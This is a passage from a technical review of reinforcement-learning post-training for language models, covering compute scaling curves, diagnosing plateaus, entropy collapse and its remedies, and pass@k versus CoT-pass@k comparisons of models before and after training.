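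In the main text, Cheng and colleagues put the bounds below 1% for stretches of u up to 0.30 wide. But in an appendix example where u rises from 0.65 to 0.95, the bound is 4.9 percentage points for the sigmoid and 1.75 for the straight line. According to the model's equations, the pass rate rises by only about 5 points over that stretch, so the sigmoid's bound is too loose to be useful there.

No theorem covers training beyond b. The proofs also allow the sigmoid's upper level A to differ from the pass rate that the simplified model eventually reaches. The derivation assumes a single training problem, so it leaves out conflict between problems, which matters in practice.

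### Larger models improve faster

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, examined how the curve changes with model size. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, and measured the pass rate on 500 held-out problems. Their formula describes the failure rate L, which is 1 minus the pass rate:

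$$\ln L = -k(N)\,\ln C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

N is the number of parameters, E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) measures how quickly failures decline with compute. For base models, one of the fits gives a K_max of 0.135 and an N₀ of 13.1 billion, from which the following values follow:

| Parameters | k | Reduction in failures when compute doubles | Increase in compute needed to halve failures |
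|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 3.2% | about 2.5 million times |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 6.4% | about 1,400 times |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 7.6% | about 430 times |
| Limit for very large models | 0.135 | 8.9% | about 170 times |

The last column extends the formula far beyond the data, but it shows how slowly a fixed model improves with additional compute. A larger model starts from a higher pass rate and improves faster, but each step takes more compute. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was initially ahead of the 72-billion one because it had completed more steps.

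Fits to the models with up to 32 billion parameters predicted the 72-billion model's rate of improvement, k, well. The evidence that k has a limit is weaker, because the formula assumes one and only one Qwen model had more than 32 billion parameters. When the team repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3 models, the formula again fitted closely, but the limit, K_max, was lower, at 0.089.

This formula has no ceiling either, since the failure rate falls towards zero as compute grows. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fit the same runs with an S-shaped curve that levels off at a failure rate above zero. When fitted to the first 30% of each run's steps, this curve predicted the rest closely. If the S-shaped curve is right, the k in their main formula roughly describes its steepest part. Both curves fit well, so we can't tell from these runs whether the models had a ceiling below 100% success.

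### How to divide a budget

A curve with total compute on the horizontal axis does not show how the laboratory divided that compute. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) measure the budget as the total number of attempts, which is the problems per batch times the attempts per problem times the number of updates. With 32 problems per batch, a budget of about a million attempts allows 4,096 updates at 8 attempts per problem, but only 64 updates at 512 attempts per problem.

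The study used about 120,000 NVIDIA H200 GPU-hours and three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems. Before this training, the model solved the easy problems on 30–60% of attempts and the hard ones on at most one attempt in 16. The team fitted a sigmoid for each number of attempts per problem, then looked for the highest curve at each budget. They fitted the curves only to checkpoints that set a new record, which suits finding the best result at each budget but hides any later decline.

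Runs with more attempts per problem improved more slowly but reached higher pass rates than runs with few attempts, which levelled off early. On the easy set, the best number of attempts rose with the budget up to 512, and raising it to 2,048 brought no further benefit. On the hard set, it stopped rising earlier. The model never solved many of those problems, so it gained more from frequent updates on the ones it occasionally solved.

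Khatri and colleagues found almost no difference between 8 and 32 attempts per problem, but they held the total batch size fixed. *IsoCompute Playbook*'s main comparison fixed the number of problems instead, so going from 8 to 512 attempts also made the batch 64 times as large. Part of the improvement may therefore be the batch-size effect that Khatri and colleagues observed, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. On the easy set, varying the number of attempts changed the validation score by 9.2%, while varying the number of problems per batch changed it by only 1.9%. When the total batch was fixed, longer runs on that set still did better with more attempts on fewer problems.

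The best allocation also depended on the measure. On easy problems, the highest pass^4 required more attempts per problem than the highest pass@4. On hard problems, the highest pass@4 required more attempts, because a large group is more likely to include a rare success. For problems that the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, using 256 attempts per problem instead of 64 improved pass@4 but lowered pass^4. A laboratory may therefore need a different training setup for reliability (pass^4) than for coverage (pass@4).

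Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide a fixed compute budget between generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters using LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. With rule-based rewards, the 3-billion-parameter model reached its highest training reward when about 72% of the compute went to updates. When a second neural network scored the reasoning, the best share for updates fell to 44–45%, partly because running that network used some of the budget.

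These percentages are not general rules. The model made only two attempts at each problem, and with all-or-nothing rewards, at least half of these pairs would carry no signal on average. On 500 outside test problems, the best settings for the different reward systems scored between 69.8% and 71.4%, a spread that chance could easily produce. Small pilot runs correctly indicated whether a high or a low share of updates would work better, but using them to choose the allocation did not beat the baseline in held-out runs. The study is more useful as a lesson in reporting, because it shows that two runs with the same total compute can follow different curves when they divide it differently.

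### Coding, planning and tasks with many steps

Cheng and colleagues trained models on mathematics and found that results on mathematics benchmarks consistently followed the fitted curves, while forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable. The average over all five benchmarks was smoother than the results on some individual benchmarks, so a curve that fits the average well may not forecast each benchmark well.

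A curve for mathematics also gives little information about other abilities. Tan and colleagues trained models only on mathematics, and the models improved on new mathematics tests ranging from primary-school problems to AIME. Their scores on coding and science questions barely moved, and some larger models got worse at logic puzzles. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, mathematics training raised the Qwen model's score on MATH500 from 75.5% to 87.4% but lowered its score on a test of calling software tools from 30.9% to 22.7%. In one case the trained model made the correct call but then invented further exchanges and repeated calls, so the grader marked it wrong. The same training data raised the tool score of Google's Gemma 3 from 43.3% to 52.6%.

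Much of the practical interest is in agents that carry out long tasks with many actions, such as repairing software or handling a customer's request. None of the four academic studies here fits compute curves to such tasks. Cheng and colleagues test planning and tool use, but they do not have an agent complete a long task. Tan and colleagues leave agent scaling to future research and expect that tools will let models achieve more with the same compute. Until someone tests the mathematics curves on agents over a long run, applying them to agents is a guess. Agents also use time differently, since they may spend much of an attempt waiting for other software to respond.

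### Telling one kind of plateau from another

A flat average pass rate can mean that a recipe has reached its limit, that the training problems are used up, that something has gone wrong in training, or that the test is too easy. Each of these should affect other measurements differently.

If the model has exhausted its data, its pass rate on the training problems may keep rising while the held-out pass rate stalls or falls. This overfitting is more likely with fewer distinct problems. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, 512 attempts per problem gave the best results at high budgets when there were 6,000 training problems, but led to overfitting when there were only 500. Tan and colleagues kept total training fixed and repeated smaller sets of problems more often. Up to 25 repetitions did no significant harm, but 100 caused overfitting.

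The longest ScaleRL run used each problem about 18 times, which is within the harmless range. That makes overfitting a less likely reason for its plateau. The comparison is loose, because one pass through 50,000 problems takes about 100 steps at Tan and colleagues' batch size, while the ScaleRL run lasted 7,400 steps. Even without overfitting, problems can stop being useful once the model solves them on every attempt. The direct test is to resume training from the plateau with new problems of medium difficulty. If the pass rate starts rising again, the old problems were the limit.

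Training faults often leave other traces, such as a growing share of attempts cut off at the length limit or a sudden change in policy entropy, but some are harder to spot. *IsoCompute Playbook* found that with batches of 8,192 attempts, a learning rate suited to smaller batches slowed progress, while raising it in proportion to batch size made training unstable. Scaling it with the square root of the batch size worked best. A run with a poorly chosen learning rate could seem to have reached a ceiling when it was only improving slowly. Repeating the run with another learning rate and another random seed would help reveal this.

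The average can also hide gains on some problems and losses on others. *IsoCompute Playbook* found that some problems in the easy set ended training with pass rates near zero, although the model had initially solved each of them on at least 30% of attempts. Updates that improved performance on other problems had apparently reduced it on these, an effect known as interference. More attempts per problem spread the improvement more evenly. Comparing each problem's pass rate at two checkpoints would distinguish interference from a plateau where little is changing.

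Scores near a benchmark's maximum are the easiest case to check, because the same checkpoints should still differ on a harder test. *IsoCompute Playbook* found that extra compute made little difference to performance on problems the starting model already solved in 60–90% of attempts, but continued to improve performance on harder problems.

These checks narrow down the possible causes of the bend in Cheng and colleagues' run with coding problems. The bend appeared on AIME 2024, where the fitted asymptote was only 47%, so an easy test cannot fully explain it. Repetition is also an unlikely cause, because by step 350 the run had used each training problem about 3.4 times on average, compared with 3.7 times in the mathematics run that did not bend. The model may have mastered too many of its training problems, the training may have developed a fault, or the recipe may have been close to its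 limit. Telling these explanations apart would take repeated runs and a continuation with new problems.

If the recipe sets the limit, the plateau should reappear with different random seeds, on harder tests and with new problems, and the fitted A should stay about the same as later measurements are added. A different recipe may still get past it. On *IsoCompute Playbook*'s easy set, runs with few attempts per problem levelled off, while runs with more attempts kept improving from the same starting model. An earlier study, BroRL, also used more attempts per problem to get past a plateau that longer training had not overcome.

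## Loss of randomness during training as an explanation of plateaus

A pass rate can also stop rising because the model's attempts at each problem become too alike for GRPO to learn from. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks this loss of variety and proposes a formula for predicting where performance will level off.

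Their measure is policy entropy, the average uncertainty of the model's next-token choices. If the model gives probability π(a) to each possible next token a, the entropy at that point in the text is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln \pi(a)$$

and policy entropy is the average over all positions in the sampled attempts. H is 0 when one token has all the probability, and ln 2, or about 0.69, when two tokens are equally likely. The average is usually low because most tokens in a solution are almost certain once the model has written the ones before. In Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, started at about 0.25. It dropped sharply within 50 training steps and soon approached zero. Researchers call this early fall entropy collapse.

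### A formula linking entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeekMath families, on mathematics and coding. They did nothing to keep entropy up. Over 2,400 updates, entropy fell towards zero while accuracy on test problems rose and levelled off. The first 200 updates accounted on average for 73% of the lost entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. By 800 updates, the figures were 94% and 93%, so the last two-thirds of training added very little accuracy.

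Accuracy R and entropy H followed a simple curve:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here a and b are constants fitted to each run, and e^H is roughly the number of tokens the model is effectively choosing between. Accuracy rises in proportion to the drop in that number. When entropy reaches zero, e^H is 1 and accuracy reaches its predicted ceiling, b − a.

Two measurements are enough to calculate the ceiling. Suppose accuracy is 20% when entropy is 0.6, and 35% when entropy has fallen to 0.2. Since e^0.6 is 1.822 and e^0.2 is 1.221, a is 0.15/0.601, or 0.25, and b is 0.35 + 0.25 × 1.221, or 0.655. The ceiling, b − a, is then about 40.5%, so this hypothetical run has only about 5.5 points left to gain.

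With the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points for mathematics and 1.2 for coding. The formula has no term for time or compute, so it gives the accuracy at a certain entropy but not when a run will reach that entropy. The fitting period covered the first 15% of training, and in the average run more than three-quarters of the gain came during it.

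When the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and two other algorithms, all three followed the same curve. The constants a and b changed with model size and training data, and the team concluded that they reflect properties of the model and the data. The three algorithms differ in how they estimate the advantage, and Khatri and colleagues also saw little effect from changing how they scaled it. The result may therefore be compatible with their finding that the ceiling depends on the recipe.

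A close fit between entropy and accuracy does not show that losing entropy limits accuracy. In these runs, both changed quickly at first and slowly later, and a curve with two adjustable constants will often fit two quantities that change this way. The fit would be just as close if entropy fell simply because the model was learning to solve its training problems.

### Why entropy falls

A language model computes a score z(a), called a logit, for each possible token and converts the scores to probabilities in proportion to e^z(a). The effect of a small change in one logit on the entropy is

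$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z(a)} = -\pi(a)\,[\ln \pi(a) + H]$$

The average of ln π(a) is −H, so the bracket measures how far the log-probability of this token lies above or below the average. Adding up the effects of all the changes Δz(a) gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln \pi(a),\ \Delta z(a)\big)$$

The covariance is positive when an update mainly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely, and entropy then falls. When the update favours unlikely tokens, the covariance is negative and entropy rises. Raising a single token's logit lowers entropy only if the token's probability is above e^(−H), where H is the current entropy.

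In the simplest case, natural policy gradient, each logit changes in proportion to the token's advantage. In ordinary policy gradient, the change is also proportional to the token's probability, so the logits of rare tokens change less. Both algorithms tend to lower entropy when likely tokens have high advantages and raise it when unlikely tokens do.

For example, a model might have only three possible answers, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.80. One update adds 1 to the logit of each correct answer, which multiplies its weight by e, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the first and third answers are correct, the weights become 1.90, 0.20 and 0.27 before rescaling. Dividing them by their sum, 2.37, gives the new probabilities.

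| Correct answers | New probabilities | New entropy | Actual change | Change predicted by the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third | 0.80, 0.08, 0.11 | 0.63 | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| Third only | 0.60, 0.17, 0.23 | 0.95 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

When both answers are correct, the update rewards them equally, but the common answer's probability rises by 10 percentage points and the rare one's by only 1.4. When only the rare answer is correct, its probability more than doubles and the distribution becomes more even.

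That increase in entropy is temporary. If the third answer is the only correct one and the model repeats the update, entropy peaks at about 0.98 after two updates, then falls to 0.78 after the third and 0.48 after the fourth, when the correct answer has a probability of 0.86. Learning a single right answer always ends in low entropy, so some of the decline during training is a sign of success.

Cui and colleagues checked the covariance formula on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each complete attempt as one choice. The covariance and the loss of entropy changed in similar ways during training, and both were large at the start. The covariance stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling. The covariance was higher on easy problems, where the attempts the model considered likely were more often correct.

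In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the fall in randomness to successful attempts. This fits the formula, because most tokens in any attempt already had high probability. Rewarding them concentrates the probabilities further, while penalising them spreads the probabilities out.

The formula assumes that the model has a separate adjustable logit for every token in every context. In a real network, all contexts share the same parameters, so an update meant for one context also changes the others. The formula is therefore an approximation, but it is accurate enough to suggest where to intervene.

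### What the remedies change

GRPO's clipping mainly restrains rare tokens. With the usual limit of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 gets no further push beyond 0.012. The limit never affects a token that starts at 0.9, because its probability would have to pass 1.08. *DAPO* raised the upper threshold from 20% to 28% so that the probabilities of rare tokens in successful attempts could rise further. When Jin and colleagues made this change with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy increased instead of collapsing. Loosening the lower threshold had the opposite effect, because it let training push unlikely tokens from failed attempts down further.

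Clipping is not the root cause of the entropy collapse, however. Xu and colleagues compared GRPO with eight updates per batch against GRPO with one. With one update, the model being trained is the same one that generated the attempts, so no token reaches a clipping threshold. Entropy still collapsed along almost the same path. Raising the upper threshold must therefore work by offsetting the fall in entropy.

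Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that act on the tokens with the highest covariance. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average token's contribution to the covariance was 0.003, while the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Clip-Cov leaves a random sample of high-covariance tokens, about 2 in 10,000 tokens overall, out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the top tokens in the update but adds a penalty for changing their probabilities. The penalty applied to 2 in 1,000 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2 in 10,000 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Intervening on so few tokens was enough to change the whole entropy curve.

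*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) criticises the two methods for comparing each token with the average over the whole batch, as if all positions were equivalent, when the theory concerns choices between tokens at the same position. The paper also objects to the sharp division between restricted and unrestricted tokens, and warns that the restricted ones may be valuable for exploration.

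An older remedy, the entropy bonus, adds αH to the quantity that training maximises. This rewards the model for staying uncertain, whether or not that helps it solve problems. Choosing α is difficult. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A value of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than with the other settings. An adaptive version from the Skywork Open Reasoner project applies the bonus only when entropy is below a chosen threshold, and increases α while entropy remains there.

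GRPO originally included a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model. Because the reference model has higher entropy, the penalty indirectly preserves randomness, but it also discourages useful changes. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, it stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy. Some long training runs periodically reset the reference model, which loosens this restraint. KL-Cov penalises only a few tokens and avoids the problem by comparing them with the model that generated the latest attempts.

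Xu and colleagues sort the tokens in each batch by whether their update is likely to raise or lower entropy. Their method, OPEFO, multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ, with λ set so that the two effects cancel. If the updates in a batch would lower entropy by 3 units and raise it by 1, then λ is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5, and each effect becomes 1.5 units. Jin and colleagues use a simpler version that adjusts the weight of all tokens from successful attempts.

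*SCOPE-RL* uses the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's attempts are. Learning from successful attempts sampled at high temperature can slow or reverse the fall in entropy. This is consistent with the covariance formula, because those attempts contain more unlikely tokens.

### How much the remedies improve results

Cui and colleagues tested their methods on seven sets of mathematics problems and compared them with GRPO alone and GRPO with a higher upper threshold. The means below are simple averages of the seven published scores and differ slightly from the averages the team reports.

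| Method | 7 billion parameters, mean | 32 billion parameters, mean | 32 billion, AIME 2024 | 32 billion, AIME 2025 | 32 billion, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 | 21.8 | 16.2 | 84.2 |
| Higher upper threshold | 39.8 | 46.5 | 35.6 | 22.3 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 | 32.3 | 22.7 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 30.8 | 84.6 |

KL-Cov improved the mean by 2.0 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. About two-thirds of the larger model's improvement came from the two AIME tests, which have only 30 problems each. With 32 attempts per problem, luck in sampling answers matters little, but another training run or another year's problems could give a noticeably different result. The higher threshold improved the larger model's AIME 2024 score by almost 14 points but lowered its MATH500 score by 7. According to the team, that run became unstable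 later in training, and its performance declined.

Xu and colleagues report that a more recent method, OPEFO, gave the best results on six mathematics benchmarks with two base models, ahead of Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and the higher threshold. *SCOPE-RL*, also more recent, reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@k. The pass@k gain is the more interesting one if it holds up, because a method that preserves variety should improve coverage as well as the pass rate.

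These results show that changing how a recipe handles entropy can improve it, but they don't establish whether higher entropy is the reason, because each method also changes which tokens the model learns from and how much each one counts. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites earlier work in which training only on high-entropy tokens improved performance more efficiently, especially in larger models. Some of the gain could therefore come from a better choice of tokens.

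### Does low entropy cause the plateau?

Experiments by Cui and colleagues suggest that the level of entropy does not by itself determine performance. The entropy bonus and the KL penalty both stabilised entropy, but the bonus brought no improvement and the penalty reduced accuracy. Only the team's own covariance methods produced a clear gain. When the team used these methods to hold entropy at different levels, it found no relationship between the level and performance.

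Two ScaleRL runs, with batches of 768 and 2,048 attempts, provide another test of the formula. They used the same model and training problems, so a and b should have been the same, and equal entropy should have meant equal accuracy. Entropy fell at almost the same rate per update in both runs, but the model trained with the larger batch did better on outside tests. Each of its updates used 2.7 times as many attempts, and it learned more from each one. The runs did not strictly meet the formula's conditions, because ScaleRL's loss keeps rare tokens that ordinary clipping would drop. But the comparison does show that a developer can't judge a run by its entropy alone.

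Jin and colleagues tested whether a model must lose entropy to improve. They measured the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training and used the adaptive bonus to keep entropy near that value during training. After an initial dip, entropy recovered and fluctuated around the target, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising. Without the bonus, entropy collapsed, and accuracy rose quickly but plateaued at a lower level. This is good evidence, though from only one model, that accuracy can improve without a loss of entropy, and it suggests that the collapse did some harm.

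In the same study, the correlation between entropy and performance varied by test. A coefficient of 1 would mean that higher entropy always came with a higher score, and −1 would mean it always came with a lower score.

| Test | Correlation of entropy with average accuracy | Correlation of entropy with pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
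| AMC 2023 (competition mathematics) | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva (mathematics) | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Because the model trained only on mathematics, the formula by Cui and colleagues would imply a strong negative correlation between entropy and average accuracy on mathematics tests. The only strong negative correlation, however, is on coding. On all five mathematics tests, pass@64 tended to be higher when entropy was higher. Randomness may therefore matter more for coverage than for the average pass rate, though these correlations are moderate at best and the pattern does not hold on the other two tests.

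Training on less data provides a further counterexample. Jin and colleagues found that smaller and less varied training sets generally led to lower entropy, but a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000.

High entropy doesn't guarantee useful exploration either. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that raising the upper clipping threshold prevented entropy collapse in Qwen3-8B, but performance still stalled later. Early in training, the most uncertain tokens included words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a change of approach. By step 80, they were more often words such as "so" and "let", which belong to fixed templates. The model was still uncertain, but less often at points where a different choice would lead to a different solution.

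A good reply to these objections is that some entropy can be necessary for progress without being sufficient. At zero entropy, all attempts at a problem are identical and provide no training signal. A run with plenty of entropy can still stall for other reasons, such as a small batch, exhausted training problems or entropy that reflects only uncertainty about wording. On this view, the ScaleRL comparison and the weak correlations show only that entropy predicts performance poorly when there is enough of it.

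It is hard to say how much entropy is enough. Even an average near zero can leave considerable variety, because entropy adds up over a long answer. At 0.01 nats per token, an attempt of 5,000 tokens has a total entropy of about 50 nats, equivalent to 72 coin flips. Much of this may be variation in phrasing, which doesn't help find a solution. Cui and colleagues leave open whether an optimal level exists. Without a threshold set in advance, the claim that entropy is necessary is hard to test, since one can attribute any plateau at low entropy to a lack of randomness and any plateau at higher entropy to something else. The share of groups with both correct and incorrect attempts is a more direct measure of whether GRPO still has something to learn from.

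### Overconfidence in wrong answers

Entropy collapse also appears to make the model's confidence a less reliable sign of whether its answer is correct. Jin and colleagues call a model well calibrated if it gives higher probability to its correct answers than to its incorrect ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally did so before training, but GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them.

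The team then varied the entropy bonus. A negative bonus of −0.001, which speeds up the collapse, made overconfidence and miscalibration worse than with GRPO alone. Positive bonuses of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced both, and the larger one reduced them more. Because the team set the bonus and the effects followed its size, this is stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation across checkpoints. The bonus may still affect calibration directly rather than through entropy.

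The narrowing gap may also help explain why entropy falls more slowly late in training. The covariance is large when the model's more likely attempts are also the ones that succeed. As correct and incorrect attempts become equally probable, the covariance shrinks, and so does its effect on entropy. No study here tests this connection, but both findings suggest it.

A miscalibrated model can have a higher pass rate and yet give users less warning when it is wrong. A system that uses the model's probabilities to choose between answers, or to decide when to ask a person for help, would work less well after such training.

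### Whether the ceiling belongs to reinforcement learning

The predicted ceiling, b − a, applies to training recipes that let entropy fall freely. Cui and colleagues say that reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, and that other groups have observed different entropy patterns with other starting models or data from other sources. In their own experiments, when the GRPO baseline had lost nearly all its entropy, the model trained with KL-Cov still had more than ten times as much and scored higher on the tests. According to the formula, higher entropy should have meant lower accuracy, so the KL-Cov run no longer followed the curve that defines the ceiling.

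Controlling entropy does not remove every plateau. The Qwen3-8B run stalled despite the higher clipping threshold, and the ScaleRL runs levelled off even though their loss protects rare tokens. With Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, the 7-billion-parameter model gained less than 3 points on average over plain GRPO, while the 32-billion one gained at least 5. Cui and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the larger model had more potential from pretraining, which it could use once its entropy no longer collapsed. If they are right, entropy control lets a run get closer to a limit set by the starting model, and a higher average accuracy cannot show whether training has gone beyond that limit.

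## Comparing models before and after training over many attempts

Researchers can test whether training has taken a model beyond its starting point by giving both versions many attempts at the same problems. If only the trained model can solve some of them, and it has not lost the ability to solve others, its lead in coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) should last however many attempts both models make. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models led when each model had one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts.

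### What the comparison found

The mathematics experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that applied GRPO directly to pretrained models. Yue and colleagues also tested two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model. They made up to 1,024 attempts per problem on the small competition sets and usually 128 on the larger ones, with the same prompts and sampling settings before and after training.

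On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. On AIME 2024, the Oat-Zero and DAPO models led their starting models by nearly 30 points at first but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. Starting models also overtook trained ones in coding and visual reasoning.

A controlled run shows how the gap developed. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones from the same collection.

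| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Coverage fell even on the training problems, although the model's pass rate on them more than quadrupled. The 5.2-point loss on the new problems amounts to about 43 problems. However, with another algorithm, Reinforce++, pass@256 ended about half a point above the starting model's on the training problems, the new problems and MATH500.

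Less random outputs explain only part of the loss in coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched that of the starting model, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. In contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had clearly higher coverage than its starting model at every number of attempts, so a model of this size can gain coverage by training on another model's solutions.

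The team draws a stronger conclusion, that all the reasoning in the trained models already exists in the starting models. Part of the evidence is that the starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. But in a published sample from LiveCodeBench, the trained model solved one problem that the starting model did not, while the starting model solved four that the trained model did not.

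The other evidence is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. Under the starting model, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the starting model's own more typical answers. This test used only two AIME problems, and an average can hide one improbable step that a solution depends on. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity by less than 1%, even though the starting model would almost never generate that token.

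### How the curves can cross

The curves cannot cross on a single problem, because the model with the higher success rate per attempt is also more likely to succeed at least once in k attempts. They can cross only if there are at least two problems and training raises the success rate on one and lowers it on another. Suppose the starting model solves an easy problem on 30% of attempts and a hard one on 2%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.1%.

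| Attempts per problem | Starting model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The starting model overtakes the trained model at seven attempts. By then the trained model is almost certain to have solved the easy problem, so more attempts help it only on the hard one, where it rarely succeeds. The curves meet again at 10,000 attempts because the trained model can still solve both problems. A crossing therefore shows that some success rates have fallen, but not that training has removed a solution from the model's support.

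Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, attribute the falling rates to interference, in which learning to solve one problem makes the model worse at another. For a small learning rate η, training on attempt y to problem x changes the log-probability of solution y′ to problem x′ by

$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, K\, A$$

where A is the advantage of the attempt and K measures how closely the two gradients align. If K is negative, rewarding the attempt makes the other solution less likely. If K is positive, the same happens when the attempt fails and training penalises it. Problems that the starting model often solves produce the most successes to reward. With 16 attempts per group, the easy problem in the example yields at least one success 99.7% of the time and the hard one only 28% of the time.

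In experiments on Qwen2.5-Math and Llama models, Nguyen and colleagues found that pass@256 fell below the starting model's after about 300 steps, while pass@1 rose. Correct solutions sampled from the starting model also became less probable during training. Across pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in the probability of these solutions were accompanied by larger drops in pass@128. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, since a model can become less likely to produce one correct solution because it has become more likely to produce another.

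Their proposed remedy provides better evidence. It trains only on problems with a low success rate and adds a penalty for forgetting the starting model's answers. With this method, pass@k rose during training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it. The experiment changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, so it can't separate their effects, but it suggests that the loss of coverage depends on the training method.

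### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts every correct final answer as a success, so luck matters more as attempts accumulate. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that starting models seem to catch up over many attempts because they can reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. In one example, Qwen2.5-32B had to find a bound on the diagonal of a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. It wrongly treated the rhombus as a square and misplaced its centre, but still reached the correct answer of 480.

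Their alternative, CoT-pass@k, is calculated like pass@k but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO-trained version on five mathematics tests, using up to 1,024 attempts. On ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up with the trained model and sometimes overtook it, as in the earlier study. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model kept a large lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k. The lead was clearest on AIME 2025, which was released after the starting model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH500 and AMC 2023, because the starting model found correct solutions within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics questions.

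Rewarding only the final answer can also improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of attempts use correct reasoning and 90% of those reach the right answer, while 10% of attempts with flawed reasoning reach it by luck. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is 0.26. Attempts with correct reasoning earn 0.90 on average and the rest earn 0.10, so training tends to make correct reasoning more common.

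This argument assumes that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more reliably than flawed reasoning, and it holds only on average. When the team reproduced DAPO's training, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly on nearly every attempt after 180 steps, yet many of the correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning. The argument also requires some attempts to contain correct reasoning, so it is compatible with the view that training only makes existing solutions more common.

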